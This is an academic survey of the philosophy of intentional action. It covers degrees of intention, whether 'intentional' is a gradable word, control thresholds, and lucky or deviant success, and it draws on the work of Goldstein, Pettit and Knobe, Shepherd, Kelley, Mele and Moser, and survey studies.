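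A second argument adapts James Joyce's defence of probabilistic degrees of belief, and does not depend on which dispositions make up an intention. Joyce treats degrees of belief as better the closer they are to the truth, and Goldstein proposes that degrees of intention are better the closer they are to the best possible outcome. Suppose someone intends to go to a party to degree 0.8 and also intends to stay away to degree 0.8. If going is best, the ideal degrees are 1 and 0, and the sum of his squared errors is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. The sum is the same if staying away is best. With degrees of 0.5 and 0.5, the sum would be 0.5 in either case, so he would do better whichever outcome is best.

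A similar calculation gives the threshold. If a full intention gains R when it matches the best outcome and loses W when it does not, it is worth having when its degree exceeds W/(W + R). The threshold of seven eighths follows if a mismatch is seven times as bad as a match is good. This reasoning assumes that intentions are good to the extent that they resemble the best outcome. If they mainly serve to settle what to do, it is hard to see any merit in being half committed to going to the party and half to staying away.

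### "I will probably go"

Ordinary speech might provide more direct evidence for partial intentions. In Lennertz's example, a man's roommate tells him on a busy Friday that they are out of eggs, and he answers, "I will probably go to the store today." His answer seems to express an intention as well as a prediction. If he then lent a neighbour the car he needs for the trip, the roommate could fairly complain that he was undermining his own plan.

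Perhaps he is expressing a partial intention. His answer sounds weaker than "I will go to the store today", and the roommate would have less reason to blame him if he didn't go. But he might instead be expressing an ordinary intention without being fully confident that he will carry it out. The roommate would then have less reason to blame him because he had given her less reason to rely on him.

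"I may go to the store today, but I may not" is slight evidence for partial intentions, because the speaker does not seem to have two contradictory full intentions. However, he may not be expressing any intention. Other sentences are evidence against the analogy with belief. "It is 75 per cent probable that I will go" does not clearly express an intention of degree 0.75, and "It is improbable that I will go" expresses a low degree of confidence but does not seem to express even a weak intention.

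Lennertz leaves open which interpretation is right but argues that each has a drawback. If the speaker has an ordinary intention, people can intend to do things without believing they will do them. Lennertz also doubts that ordinary commitments, such as a commitment to collect the children from practice, come in degrees, so if the speaker has only a partial intention, people can intend things without being committed to them in the ordinary sense. The first drawback seems smaller, because Davidson's example of the typist already suggests that people can intend to do something without believing they will succeed.

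McGinn, in *Degrees of Intention*, likewise observes that we don't normally talk of half intending to drink a beer. Intending seems to be like knowing, which a person either does or doesn't do. But intentions are produced by beliefs and desires, which come in degrees, so we might expect intentions to inherit their strength. On McGinn's account, intentions connect these graded causes with actions that either happen or don't, and so take on features of both. McGinn suggests dividing the concept in two. Intentions as products of belief and desire would come in degrees, while intentions as immediate triggers of action would be either operative or not.

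This may explain why people have conflicting intuitions, but it doesn't show that there are two kinds of intention. The causes and effects of intentions don't determine whether intentions themselves come in degrees. A graded cause can have an all-or-nothing effect, as when gradually increasing pressure flips a switch. An all-or-nothing event can also depend on a graded state, as when a glass breaks because it is fragile.

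### From intending to acting intentionally

Even if intentions come in degrees, it doesn't follow that acting intentionally does. If Susan intends to degree 0.95 to visit a cathedral and then visits it, she does not visit it 95 per cent intentionally. We need a further principle to connect the degree of an intention to whether, or how far, the act is intentional. If any degree of intention is enough, or if the degree must reach a threshold, acting intentionally is still all-or-nothing. Only a principle that gives the act the same degree as the intention would make acting intentionally a matter of degree, and this has implausible results. If the man with the overdue books remembers to return them, he returns them just as intentionally as someone who had no backup plan. Philosophers who think that acts can be more or less intentional can appeal to something else, such as the agent's degree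 of control.

Degrees of intention also don't provide a natural middle position for tolerated effects. Goldstein distinguishes them from degrees of belief, so an agent can be nearly certain of an effect while intending it only to a low degree. But under the laws of probability, the degrees of intention for an effect and for its absence must add up to 1. If the builder intends to wake the neighbours to degree 0.1, he intends not to wake them to degree 0.9. That is above the threshold of seven eighths, so he would fully intend not to wake them.

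Goldstein describes an agent who foresees an effect and actively looks for ways to prevent it. A builder who wraps his drill in a blanket might fit this description, but our builder simply puts up with waking the neighbours. He is not trying to wake them or to keep them asleep. Setting both degrees of intention at 0.5 would avoid saying that he fully intends either outcome, but it would imply that he is half committed to waking people he is not trying to wake at all.

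The theory could instead assign no degree of intention to tolerated effects such as their waking, since Goldstein allows that not every event need have one. This would fit Beddor and Goldstein's view in *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention* that rational agents must intend the means to their ends but need not intend every consequence they foresee.

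## The view that acting intentionally rests on a graded quality

If acting intentionally depends on something that comes in degrees, that thing probably isn't intention. Philosophers have looked instead at the agent's attitude to the outcome, how strongly he expected it, and how much control he had over it.

A theory can use these graded qualities in two ways. "Intentional" might be a gradable adjective like "warm" or "rich", so that acts are more or less intentional and the standard for calling them intentional shifts with context. Or acting intentionally might be all-or-nothing but require a certain amount of control.

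### A word like "warm"

Pettit and Knobe, in *The Pervasive Impact of Moral Judgment*, argue that we judge whether an act is intentional by placing the agent's attitude to the outcome on a scale from "con" to "pro" and comparing it with the attitude that people are supposed to have. We call the act intentional if the agent's attitude is at least slightly more favourable than this default. They compare this to how coffee at room temperature seems cold while beer seems warm, because coffee is supposed to be hotter than that and beer colder. They use this account to explain why people usually say that the indifferent chairman harmed the environment intentionally but deny that he helped it intentionally. People are supposed to oppose harming the environment and favour helping it, so his indifference is more favourable than the default for harm but less favourable than the default for help.

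Suppose, for illustration, that the scale runs from −10, for someone who would do almost anything to avoid an outcome, to +10, for someone who longs for it, and that a decent person's attitude to waking sleeping neighbours is about −4. A builder who doesn't care either way is at 0, well to the pro side of that default, so he wakes them intentionally. If the neighbours had asked him to wake them for an early flight, the default might be +3, and the indifferent builder would not wake them intentionally. Because he is trying to make the hole in the wall, his attitude to it is on the pro side of any reasonable default, so he makes it intentionally.

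The builder in the original example regrets the noise, and if his regret puts him at −4 or below, the model implies that he does not wake the neighbours intentionally. There is some evidence that people judge such cases this way. Cova's *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action* describes a case that Mele and Cushman tested, in which a woman has to fill in a pond to prevent a mosquito infestation. She deeply regrets that this will sadden the children who play beside it, and most participants said that she did not make them sad intentionally. On Pettit and Knobe's model, caring about a bad effect in the right way makes it less intentional, whereas Bratman had wondered whether caring about a side effect helps to make it intentional. The model may fit how people talk, but it has the awkward implication that two bombers with the same plan and the same knowledge could drop the same bomb, and only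 the less sorry of them would kill the children intentionally.

Pettit and Knobe tested another prediction of the model. If an indifferent agent seems more in favour of an outcome when it is bad, he should also seem less opposed to it. They asked 56 students about a chief executive who rejects a policy only because it would reduce profits. The students rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that he was opposed to the policy's effect on the environment. Agreement averaged 3.4 when the policy would have helped the environment and 2.3 when it would have harmed it. Both averages are below the midpoint, so the students mostly disagreed that he was opposed, but the difference was in the predicted direction.

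Standards also shift with how bad an outcome is, even when no one's attitude is in question. Egré and Cova (2015), in *Moral asymmetries and the semantics of many*, cite a study in which pregnant women rated a 1 in 307 chance that a child would have Down syndrome as higher than a 1 in 28 chance that a child would have insomnia. In Egré and Cova's first experiment, participants given a scenario in which five of ten children died were more willing to say that many children had died than that many had survived.

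Egré and Cova express the common pattern as a comparison between a degree and a standard. An act is intentional if its degree of "intentionalness" is at least as high as the standard for acts of that kind. The chairman's harming and helping can have exactly the same degree, *d*, and still receive different descriptions if

standard for harming ≤ *d* < standard for helping.

It is therefore consistent to call only the harm intentional, just as it is to call only the beer warm. However, Egré and Cova chose to test the word "many" partly because its scale is just the whole numbers, and they acknowledge that the scale for "intentional" is less clear.

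### Two scales for one word

Egré had earlier proposed that "intentional" involves two scales, one for how much the agent desires an outcome and one for how far it is foreseeable as a consequence of the act. The builder's four effects, and the lucky guess from the variant, fall on these scales roughly as follows:

| Effect | How much does he want it? | How far does he expect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the job | A great deal | Almost certain |
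| Making the hole | As much as he needs it for the job | Almost certain |
| Waking the neighbours | Not at all, and he is sorry about it | Almost certain |
| Cutting the cable | Not at all | Not at all |
| Variant: striking the post | A great deal | About one chance in ten |

The scales need careful definition to give these results. The builder would rather have glued the bracket to the wall, so the scale of desire has to measure what he wants given his options, not what he would like best. The other scale should measure what he actually foresees, because an unread wiring diagram in his van would have made the damage to the cable more foreseeable without making the cutting any more intentional.

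Adding a scale of expectation helps with cases of luck. A scale that measured only attitude would place striking the post beside finishing the job, because the builder is equally in favour of both. Pettit and Knobe met a related difficulty with the case of a man who presses keys at random to defuse or detonate a bomb, knowing that he has one chance in ten million of entering the right code. Students agreed more strongly that he intended to detonate the bomb (5.6 out of 7) than that he intended to defuse it (3.8), although they thought he wanted the two outcomes equally. Pettit and Knobe admit that the scale from con to pro does not predict this, because the man is unusual in his low expectation of success, not in his attitude. With a second scale, the standard for expectation could also shift with how bad the outcome is.

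But two scales don't produce a single ranking. Waking the neighbours is near the top for expectation and at the bottom for desire, and striking the post is the other way round. We can say which is more intentional only if we have a rule for weighing expectation against desire, and it isn't obvious what that rule would be. Still, the two scales do show that these acts are hard to classify for opposite reasons.

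### "Very intentionally" and "half intentionally"

Pettit and Knobe illustrate how gradable adjectives usually behave by pointing out that something can be more or less expensive, very expensive, or expensive for a T-shirt. They don't apply these tests to "intentional", and applying them gives mixed results.

"More intentional" sounds acceptable. "Very intentionally" is also possible, but it doesn't seem to mean that an action ranks high on Egré's scales. Someone who says "She very intentionally left him off the guest list" is stressing that the omission was pointed or that it was no accident. The builder fully wants and expects to make the hole, but it would be odd to say that he makes it very intentionally unless someone suspected that the drill had slipped. Unlike "expensive for a T-shirt", "intentional for a side effect" hardly makes sense.

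"Half intentionally" also has a use, as when a man half intentionally leaves his umbrella at a friend's flat because part of him wants an excuse to go back. The phrase suggests a mixed motive, or one he hasn't quite admitted to himself. It would be strange to say that the builder half intentionally woke the neighbours, since he had no wish to wake them, or that he half intentionally struck the post, since he was wholeheartedly trying to strike it. So the phrase doesn't fit the two kinds of case that a halfway position was supposed to describe.

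The linguists Kennedy and McNally show that which of these modifiers a word accepts depends on whether its scale is open or closed, and on whether its standard is absolute or relative to a context. A glass can be half full because it can be completely full, but a person can't be half tall. "Completely unintentional" sounds as natural as "completely dry", whereas "completely warm" is odd. This suggests that "intentional" may be closer to "dry" than to "warm". If so, the comparison with coffee and beer is less helpful than it looks, because it depends on a standard that shifts easily with context, and the standard for "dry" is fairly stable.

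These are only a few phrases, and speakers may differ about them. Pettit and Knobe could also accept the results, since they claim only that concepts such as intending and being in favour have a structure like that of gradable adjectives. "Intentional" might also work like "elected": a candidate is either elected or not, even though this depends on how many votes they get.

### Degrees of control

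On the other proposal, acting intentionally depends on how much control the agent has, as being elected depends on how many votes a candidate gets. In *The Contours of Control*, Shepherd explains degrees of control by how reliably an agent can carry out an intention. We imagine many situations in which the agent tries to carry out the intention, and take the proportion in which the agent succeeds. If Bill aims at the bullseye in 100 situations and hits it in 11, his degree of control over hitting it is 0.11. We can also use a less demanding measure of success. Bill's dart lands within an inch of the bullseye 46 times and within five inches 82 times, so he has considerable control over roughly where it goes.

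A single success therefore shows very little about control. In another of Shepherd's examples, a hopeless batter called Frankie shuts his eyes, swings and hits a home run. He did what he intended, but if the pitch had been slightly faster or higher, he would almost certainly have missed.

The result depends on which situations we imagine. If the post and the builder's guess are in the same places every time, he strikes the post every time. To show that he was lucky, we have to vary the location of the post, which he doesn't know. He might then succeed in ten situations out of 100, or in 95 if his detector were working. Shepherd distinguishes several useful ways of choosing the situations, which differ in whether they vary the surroundings and whether they include conflicting motives. Including conflicting motives matters for a basketball player who makes 91 per cent of his free throws but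 misses when he is nervous at the end of a close game. Shepherd therefore doubts that a person's "total control" refers to anything precise. Anyone who says that acting intentionally requires enough control must then say which measure of control is relevant and how much is enough.

Shepherd also uses success rates to exclude flukes. A success counts as an exercise of control only if it comes about in one of the ways that normally produce the agent's successes. In Davidson's example, a gunman misses his intended victim, but the shot stampedes wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. This success doesn't count, because missed shots rarely kill people that way. Agents can still act intentionally on their first attempt, because success rates are measured across hypothetical situations, and agents need only be able to succeed repeatedly in those.

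This account is better suited to lucky success than to tolerated side effects. The builder would succeed nearly every time if he were trying to wake the neighbours with his drill. But he has no intention of waking them, so there is no success rate to measure. This fits Shepherd's view that Harman's sniper does not intentionally alert the enemy.

Shepherd holds that for an action to be intentional, what the agent does has to match the intention closely enough. On this view, how close the match must be depends on the activity, and for many activities the line between intentional and non-intentional action is vague. The account requires only that some level of match be sufficient, and it does not explain why one level is sufficient rather than another.

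### What could fix the control threshold

Kelley (2024), in *Separating Action and Knowledge*, calls this the threshold problem. A novice who sinks a basket from the far end of the court has some control over the ball, but not enough to sink it intentionally. We can't find out how much control is enough by studying the throw, however closely we look. Similarly, doctors couldn't read the cutoff for a fever off a thermometer. They chose it because they wanted to know which patients to worry about.

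Kelley's answer is that practical norms fix the threshold. She means all the norms by which we assess what people do, and not only moral ones. Part of what makes an act intentional, on this view, is that it would be appropriate to assess the agent for it in some way, and the control needed for acting intentionally is whatever amount makes such an assessment appropriate. She lists five kinds of assessment that might be the relevant one:

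- holding the agent morally responsible;
- saying that the agent ought or ought not to have done it;
- evaluating the agent's character;
- giving the agent credit for it;
- giving the act priority when we decide what to evaluate.

She thinks moral responsibility is a poor candidate for the graded quality, because we hold people responsible for negligence, which isn't intentional. She doesn't choose among the other candidates in this paper.

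Kelley offers two arguments that norms play this role. One appeals to surveys, including Nadelhoffer's, in which people were more willing to call a lucky guess intentional when lives depended on it than when only money did. The other is that we use the concept of intentional action to track both a distinctive kind of control and what people are assessable for. She argues that a single concept can track both only if the two thresholds coincide. This seems too strong, since a concept could track both tolerably well if the thresholds were close. But Kelley can fall back on the weaker claim that norms influence the control threshold without fixing it.

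The weaker claim is enough for her main purpose in that paper, which is to reject Anscombe's view that people always know what they are doing intentionally. Knowledge also has a threshold, since a belief needs enough support to count as knowledge. Kelley argues that practical norms affect the two thresholds differently. When someone guesses at a code to prevent a disaster, the high stakes may reduce the control he needs to enter it intentionally, but they increase the evidence he would need before relying on the assumption that he is entering the right one. If the thresholds can move in opposite directions, an act can pass one and not the other. Kelley also gives an example without high stakes, in which a beginner solves a Rubik's cube against the clock. The beginner doesn't know she has a natural talent, so she has no good reason to believe that she is solving the cube, but she solves it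 through skill and seems to do so intentionally.

### What the concept is for

In *The Normative Function of Intentional Action*, Kelley (2026) develops the last suggestion on her list. If you sit outside a café on a busy street, within seconds you might see a couple walking, a dog barking, someone tripping and a child laughing, and you could evaluate any of these. You can't attend to them all, so you need a way to select which to evaluate first. Kelley proposes that the concept of intentional action provides one. It is a proxy because it picks out fairly well what is worth evaluating, without referring to it. She argues that such a proxy should meet three conditions.

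It should be accurate, picking out roughly the things people do that deserve priority. We evaluate what people do partly to change their behaviour and partly to learn about them. According to Kelley, intentional actions suit both purposes because people consciously control them and they express the agent's aims. Tripping over a kerb is harder to correct by criticism, and we learn less about the person from it.

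We often see only a moment of someone's life, but that is usually enough to tell whether they acted intentionally. If a woman greets a man in the street, you can usually tell that she did it intentionally, even though you may not find out for weeks that the greeting offended him, or that greetings are rude where they live.

We are usually quick to see what people are doing intentionally. Anscombe observed that any adult who saw her sitting in a chair writing would know at once that she was writing, but would need some thought to work out how she was affecting the acoustics of the room.

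A quick proxy will make mistakes. Someone who hurts another person by falling downstairs with untied shoelaces may deserve criticism, although the fall was unintentional. Kelley replies that we often can't tell at a glance whether someone should have been more careful, so a proxy that ignores negligence requires less information. She also argues that other concepts would be worse proxies. To know whether people act of their own free will, for instance, we might have to find out whether they are addicted, exhausted or under threat.

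Kelley uses conflicts between the conditions to explain why people disagree about tolerated effects. The chairman doesn't intend to harm the environment, but he knows that he will harm it, settles on doing so, and in a sense prefers harming it to giving up the programme. Kelley describes this as a middling degree of control, and the builder's control is also middling. Accuracy is a reason to say that he wakes the neighbours intentionally, since their lost sleep matters and he could have chosen to spare them, but ease is a reason not to, because it takes less effort to apply a concept only to cases that closely resemble the standard ones. People who weigh accuracy and ease differently will disagree about whether he wakes the neighbours intentionally, even if they agree about what he wants and knows.

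Kelley explains the influence of morality in the same way. We usually don't know at first whether an effect is good or bad, but people who read a description of the harm in a survey learn this without effort, so they use it. This information can affect their verdict only when there is some control. Forgetting a partner's birthday may matter a great deal, but nobody forgets it intentionally, because forgetting involves none of the relevant control.

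This explanation of why the hard cases are hard is attractive but very flexible. Kelley also applies it to whether animals act intentionally, and there each concern supports the opposite answer from before. Many animals show nearly all the usual signs of control, so ease favours counting their behaviour as intentional, while accuracy counts against it because evaluating animal behaviour is rarely a priority. If either concern can favour either answer, the theory can accommodate almost any disagreement after the fact. To test it, we would need to measure how urgently people think an act needs evaluating before asking them whether it was intentional.

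"Middling control" is also ambiguous. Kelley, in *A Control Theory of Action*, gives three conditions for control, concerning the agent's aim, what would happen in other circumstances, and what explains the movement. The builder reliably wakes the neighbours without aiming to. In the variant, he is trying to hit the post but does not do so reliably. Calling control middling in both cases hides this difference, which Egré's two scales distinguish.

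The idea of a proxy raises a further difficulty. Kelley compares intentional action with a writing sample that a philosophy department might use to judge whether an applicant is ready for a doctorate. If the department learns from another source that the applicant isn't ready, it should change its mind about the applicant, but not about the quality of the writing sample. Similarly, learning that an effect is harmful gives us a reason to evaluate the act sooner, but it is unclear why it should also make the act more intentional. Kelley's best reply is probably that the quality of a writing sample does not depend on the department's purposes, whereas something has to set the threshold for acting intentionally, and our purposes are a plausible candidate.

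### Blame and facts about the mind

If norms set the threshold, our moral opinions could affect whether the builder wakes the neighbours intentionally without affecting what he wants, expects or controls. Similarly, when a country lowers its alcohol limit for drivers, some who were under the limit are now over it, with no more alcohol in their blood. Acting intentionally would then be only partly a fact about the builder's mind.

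Some evidence about the related word "desire" is consistent with this view. *Moral evaluation shapes linguistic reports of others’ psychological states, not theory-of-mind judgments* suggests that moral standards may affect whether people say the chairman had a desire to harm or help the environment, but those standards did not affect how participants used the idea of desire to predict his choices. People can apparently describe the same state of mind differently without making different assumptions about it.

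The more serious worry is circularity. We often ask whether someone acted intentionally in order to decide how much to blame him, and there would be little point in asking if the answer already depended on how much we blamed him. Kelley avoids the most direct form of this circularity because her threshold depends on whether it is appropriate to assess the agent, not on the result of the assessment. However, it is just as appropriate to assess the chairman for helping the environment as for harming it. To explain why the harm seems more intentional, Kelley adds that evaluating bad acts plausibly takes priority over evaluating good ones. The threshold then depends partly on whether the effect is bad, even if it doesn't depend on blame.

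Blame itself may also matter. Zyglewicz and Maćkiewicz (2018), in *Objective and epistemic gradability*, discuss a thesis of Hindriks and colleagues that people who blame the chairman more also agree more strongly that he harmed the environment intentionally. If this is right, blame might lower the threshold or distort people's judgement of whether he reached it. The stronger agreement could also reflect greater confidence in a yes-or-no verdict. Cova argues against treating the whole effect as a bias, since similar patterns appear in cases where blame plays no part. But that isn't enough for Kelley, who has to show that people use the concept correctly when they take the harm into account, not just that they take it into account.

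### A line on a smooth scale

Suppose the builder's detector is only partly broken. If it finds the post 95 per cent of the time, he hits the post intentionally, but if it finds the post no more than 10 per cent of the time, he hits it by luck. We can imagine a series of detectors between these two, each one percentage point more reliable than the last. If acting intentionally is all-or-nothing, it seems that one of these small improvements must turn a lucky hit into an intentional one, and any percentage we choose as the threshold looks arbitrary.

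Shepherd's appeal to vagueness removes the need for an exact percentage. Some men are clearly bald even though no particular number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, and some actions can likewise be clearly intentional without a precise boundary. Vagueness doesn't explain why the boundary falls in one region of the scale rather than another, but Kelley's account could help explain this. Nothing special happens in the body at exactly 38°C, but a much higher or lower definition of fever would be less useful to doctors. Similarly, a threshold that counted every wild guess as intentional, or one that counted almost nothing as intentional, would be a poor guide to what to evaluate.

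This is a reason for putting the line in one place rather than another, if we need a line. But priority comes in degrees, so we could give the builder waking the neighbours more attention than a sneeze and less than a punch, without sorting all three into two groups. Kelley could answer that sorting into two groups takes less effort. That is plausible for someone glancing around a busy street, but less so for someone who has all the facts and plenty of time to consider them.

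McGinn suggests that philosophers find intentional actions less mysterious to talk about than intentions, because intentions seem to be both graded and ungraded. If the control view is right, the same is true of intentional actions. The builder's control over striking the post rises smoothly as his detector improves, but the word "intentionally" either applies or doesn't. Someone can know that the builder was trying to strike the post, that he guessed, and that he would have succeeded one time in ten, and still not have decided whether he struck it intentionally.

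## Success by luck and how much control is needed

The main views differ on whether the builder who guesses the post's location strikes it intentionally. He does if acting intentionally takes only an intention and its fulfilment, but probably doesn't if it also takes a certain amount of control, since his chance of success was about one in ten. Neither view easily explains Butler's problem, in which Brown has the same chance of throwing a six as of killing Smith with the revolver, yet most people think that only the killing is intentional.

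Many readers who sent Butler solutions thought the difference was moral. Nadelhoffer quotes Butler's reply: "Nonsense!" Brown could just as easily have shot a bottle intentionally under the same conditions. Mele and Sverdlik instead questioned the comparison. Brown throws a six as a means of winning the game, but killing Smith is his end. They therefore argue that we should compare the killing with winning the game, and throwing the six with firing the gun.

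Nadelhoffer tested both ideas on 240 undergraduates, each of whom read one version of the story and answered one question about it. In every version, Brown has a one-in-six chance of getting what he hopes for, and he gets it. When he uses a die to kill Smith, rolling a six sets off a bomb in Smith's building. The table shows the share of students who said Brown did the thing intentionally.

| What Brown does | As part of a game | In order to kill Smith |
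|---|---|---|
| Rolls a six | 10% | 55% |
| Wins the game, or kills Smith, by rolling a six | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| Hits the bull's-eye, or kills Smith, with the revolver | 75% | 92.5% |

Mele and Sverdlik were right that ends and means make a difference, since far more students thought that Brown won the game intentionally than thought that he rolled the six intentionally. Butler was partly right too. Three quarters of the students said that Brown hit a paper target intentionally, so people don't need a moral reason to treat the revolver differently from the die. A likely explanation is that chance decides only whether the gun fires and Brown's careful aim does the rest, whereas nothing he can do makes a six more likely. But every figure is higher when Brown is killing someone, and the increase is greatest for rolling the six, where he has no skill to exercise. (These are shares of people, so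 a verdict that divides a class evenly doesn't show that the act was half intentional.)

### Success by the wrong route

A success can also be accidental because of how it comes about, as when the gunman's missed shot stampeded the pigs that killed his victim. In another of Davidson's examples, a climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope, and knows he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the very movement that gives him what he wanted, but he doesn't let go intentionally.

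Philosophers call such causes deviant. They are a problem for any theory on which an act is intentional because the agent's intention, or his beliefs and desires, caused it. Such a theory has to specify what counts as causing the act in the right way. A deviant cause can still make its effect very likely. A nervous climber might be almost certain to lose his grip whenever he thought of dropping someone, and he still wouldn't drop them intentionally.

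In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) argues that adding detail to the agent's plan doesn't exclude deviant causes. Davidson's gunman presumably planned for the bullet to hit his victim in the chest, which rules out the case where he misses and the shot stampedes wild pigs that trample her. But suppose the bullet hits her chest, a bulletproof vest stops it, and the impact knocks her onto a knife that kills her. We could add to the plan that the bullet itself must kill her. Even then, an invisible superhero might take over a stray bullet and steer it along the exact path the gunman had planned. The gunman wouldn't have killed her intentionally, even though everything went according to his plan.

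Di Nucci concludes that all these agents lack control. Carter and Shepherd (2023), in *Intentional action and knowledge-centered theories of control*, describe this appeal to control as a common explanation of why intentional actions are not accidental, since they involve control and control rules out accident. It is hard to say what sort of control rules out accident and how much of it an agent needs.

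### Mele and Moser's definition

Shepherd considers Mele and Moser's definition of 1994 the most detailed yet. In slightly simplified form, it states that an agent does something intentionally if and only if:

1. she does it, and her doing it is an action;
2. in doing it, she suitably follows a plan contained in one of her intentions, so that the plan guides her;
3. either (a) the process by which she does it doesn't differ significantly from the one that her evidence clearly indicates, or (b) her doing it in that way manifests a suitably reliable skill; and
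4. the route she follows is, in her circumstances, a suitably reliable way of doing it, and this depends appropriately on her having reliable control over whether she succeeds.

The second condition excludes the unnerved climber, whose plan, if he had one, did not guide his fingers. The third deals with coincidences that occur while an agent follows her plan. In Mele and Moser's example, a supervisor at a concert hall gives men blue admission slips from her left pocket and women red ones from her right. She wears white gloves and doesn't look at the slips. The slip she hands to Harry is really white litmus paper, which turns blue when he touches it. Harry gets a blue slip, as she intended, but not by the process her evidence indicated.

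Skill provides an alternative because people can succeed intentionally even when their evidence is misleading. Quillien's *Luck and intentional action* mentions a case that Mele and Cushman tested, in which an excellent bowler believes the pins are made of stone and that he has almost no chance of knocking them down. The pins are ordinary wooden ones, and he knocks them down easily. Most people said he did so intentionally.

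Di Nucci presents the superhero case as a counterexample to this definition, but the third condition already excludes it, because the gunman had no evidence that anyone would steer the bullet and its arrival didn't manifest his skill. Di Nucci is right that the plan alone can't exclude luck, but the case shows only that Mele and Moser need their other conditions to do so.

The fourth condition excludes successes against long odds. Mele and Moser use "reliable" to mean roughly that someone who knew the agent's skills and accurate evidence could reasonably predict her success. Nobody could reasonably predict that the builder's guess would succeed, or that Brown would kill Smith, since his revolver probably won't fire. The definition therefore seems to imply that Brown doesn't kill Smith intentionally.

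The condition also excludes some successes that are almost certain. Mike throws two dice and will win $20 unless he gets a double six. His chance of winning is 35 in 36, or about 97 per cent, but Mele and Moser say that he doesn't intentionally throw something other than a double six, because he has no control over how the dice land. On their view, even a very likely success can be a matter of luck.

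### Shepherd's definition

Shepherd replaces most of these conditions with his account of control, which depends on how often the agent would succeed in similar circumstances. On his definition, an agent does something intentionally if and only if:

1. a plan of hers causes her behaviour;
2. the behaviour matches a relevant part of the plan closely enough;
3. it does so because she exercised control over it;
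4. the behaviour is close enough to the type of act in question; and
5. the plan is a good one, in that following it with a certain degree of control is a reliable way of performing an act of that type.

Suppose a man in Cleveland plans to fly to Los Angeles but boards the wrong plane, which strong winds then blow to Los Angeles. He arrives where he meant to go, but his behaviour doesn't match his plan, so he may not have gone there intentionally. The third condition excludes deviant causes, since an agent exercises control only when she succeeds by a route that normally leads to success. But it doesn't exclude every lucky success. Shepherd accepts that someone who succeeds only 4 per cent of the time may do so without deviance. The builder's drill also reaches the post without deviance, but his plan is poor because drilling at a guessed spot usually fails.

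The nervous climber who always loses his grip is harder for Shepherd to exclude, because his nervousness would reliably lead to success. Shepherd replies that if the climber planned to let go in a particular way, losing his grip doesn't match his plan. If he planned only to let go somehow, Shepherd thinks he is like an angel balanced on the head of a pin who intends to fall. Any movement would make the angel fall, so its success is easy, but Shepherd says it isn't deviant. This seems right about the angel, which has at least started to carry out its plan. But Davidson's climber may never have chosen to let go at all, and a reliable tremor doesn't seem to make up for that.

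Shepherd disagrees with Mele and Moser about Mike and the dice. He imagines a basketball player, Nash, who makes 92 per cent of his free throws. Nash sometimes misses even when he has concentrated and done everything he could, because a dependable process occasionally fails. If dependability is the most we can ask of Nash, Shepherd sees no clear reason to ask more of Mike. He therefore accepts that Mike's throw can be intentional, though he admits that this is unintuitive. Requiring agents to be able to change the odds would not help because, as Joshua Gert pointed out, someone can kill intentionally by triggering a device with a fixed 92 per cent chance of killing.

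But Nash could have missed on purpose, whereas Mike would have thrown the dice in just the same way if he had wanted a double six. John Bishop made this sort of sensitivity to what the agent intends part of his definition of control. Shepherd objects that someone might be able to carry out her actual plan in many circumstances even if she couldn't carry out any variation on it.

Ordinary judgements seem to depend on both reliability and sensitivity. Quillien describes experiments by Ericson and colleagues in which a child wants a pink gumball and gets one from a machine that contains mostly pink ones. People were more willing to say that she got it intentionally when more of the gumballs were pink. They were also more willing to say so when she could have used a machine with mostly grey ones than when she had only one machine, although her chance of getting a pink one was the same. Mike,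 like the child with only one machine, would have done the same thing whatever he wanted.

The two definitions also seem to conflict over a success that is reliable for reasons the agent doesn't know. Pavese and Henne described a game-show contestant who presses a button that is supposed to open one of ten doors at random. She hopes for door three and doesn't know that the button always opens it. Participants denied that she opened it intentionally. Mele and Moser's third condition gives this result, because her evidence indicates a random process and she has no relevant skill. Shepherd treats misleading evidence as a defect only because it usually leads to worse plans, but her plan couldn't fail. He could reply that we should compare her with contestants whose buttons really are random. Quillien suggests that participants may imagine the case this way, since a rigged game is abnormal.

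### Guessing a code and missing one's aim

Neither definition mentions the stakes, but people's answers seem to depend on them. Kelley reports a 2005 study in which Nadelhoffer gave 40 undergraduates three stories about a man named Fred. In each, Fred has to enter a ten-digit code and correctly guesses it, at odds of one in ten billion. In one story he is angry about losing his job at a nuclear plant and causes a meltdown that kills thousands of people. In another he prevents an explosion and saves thousands. In the third he wins $1,000,000 on a lottery machine.

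| What Fred does | Entered the code intentionally | Brought about the outcome intentionally |
|---|---|---|
| Causes a meltdown | 67% | 83% |
| Prevents an explosion | 38% | 73% |
| Wins the lottery | 20% | 33% |

Most students thought that Fred intentionally caused or prevented the disaster, and most denied that he intentionally won the lottery. As with Brown, they were more willing to say that he achieved his end intentionally than that he used the means intentionally. But whether he was doing good or harm affected their answers about entering the code much more than their answers about the outcome.

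Knobe found a similar pattern when he varied an agent's skill, and Cova, Dupoux and Jacob (2012) give the figures in *On Doing Things Intentionally*. Jake fires a rifle either at a target to win a contest or at his aunt to inherit her money. When he was an expert shot, 79 per cent of participants said he hit the bull's-eye intentionally and 95 per cent said he killed his aunt intentionally. When he was a poor shot whose hand slipped on the barrel, the figures were 28 and 76 per cent, a drop of 51 points in the contest but only 19 in the murder. Quillien found the same pattern among 198 people, using a seven-point scale.

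These stories differ in more than morality. Steve Guglielmo and Bertram Malle point out that participants may think a person is easier to hit than a bull's-eye, so the killing would require less luck. Brown's die avoids this problem, because a six is equally likely whether it wins a game or sets off a bomb. Jake's success is also accidental in two ways, since he was unlikely to hit anything and, because he slipped, the shot that hit wasn't the one he was trying to fire. Most people still called the killing intentional, so moral considerations may affect judgements about deviant causes as well as odds.

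### Whether control is necessary

Nadelhoffer takes the results to show that skill is not necessary for acting intentionally, at least in the ordinary sense. But if we removed the control requirement from the definitions, they would imply that Brown rolls a six intentionally in an ordinary game and that Fred wins the lottery intentionally. Most students denied both. Anyone who thinks control is unnecessary must therefore add a condition specifying when it is unnecessary.

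Paulo Sousa and Colin Holbrook distinguish two concepts of intentional action. As Cova and colleagues describe their view, the simple concept requires only that one do what one intends, while the composite concept also requires that one follow one's plan and rely on a dependable ability. On this view, blameworthy acts such as murder make people think of the simple concept. This fits Jake's case, but 73 per cent of students said that Fred intentionally prevented an explosion, which isn't blameworthy. The simple concept also doesn't explain why fewer students said that Brown rolled the six intentionally than said that he killed Smith intentionally, since he intended both.

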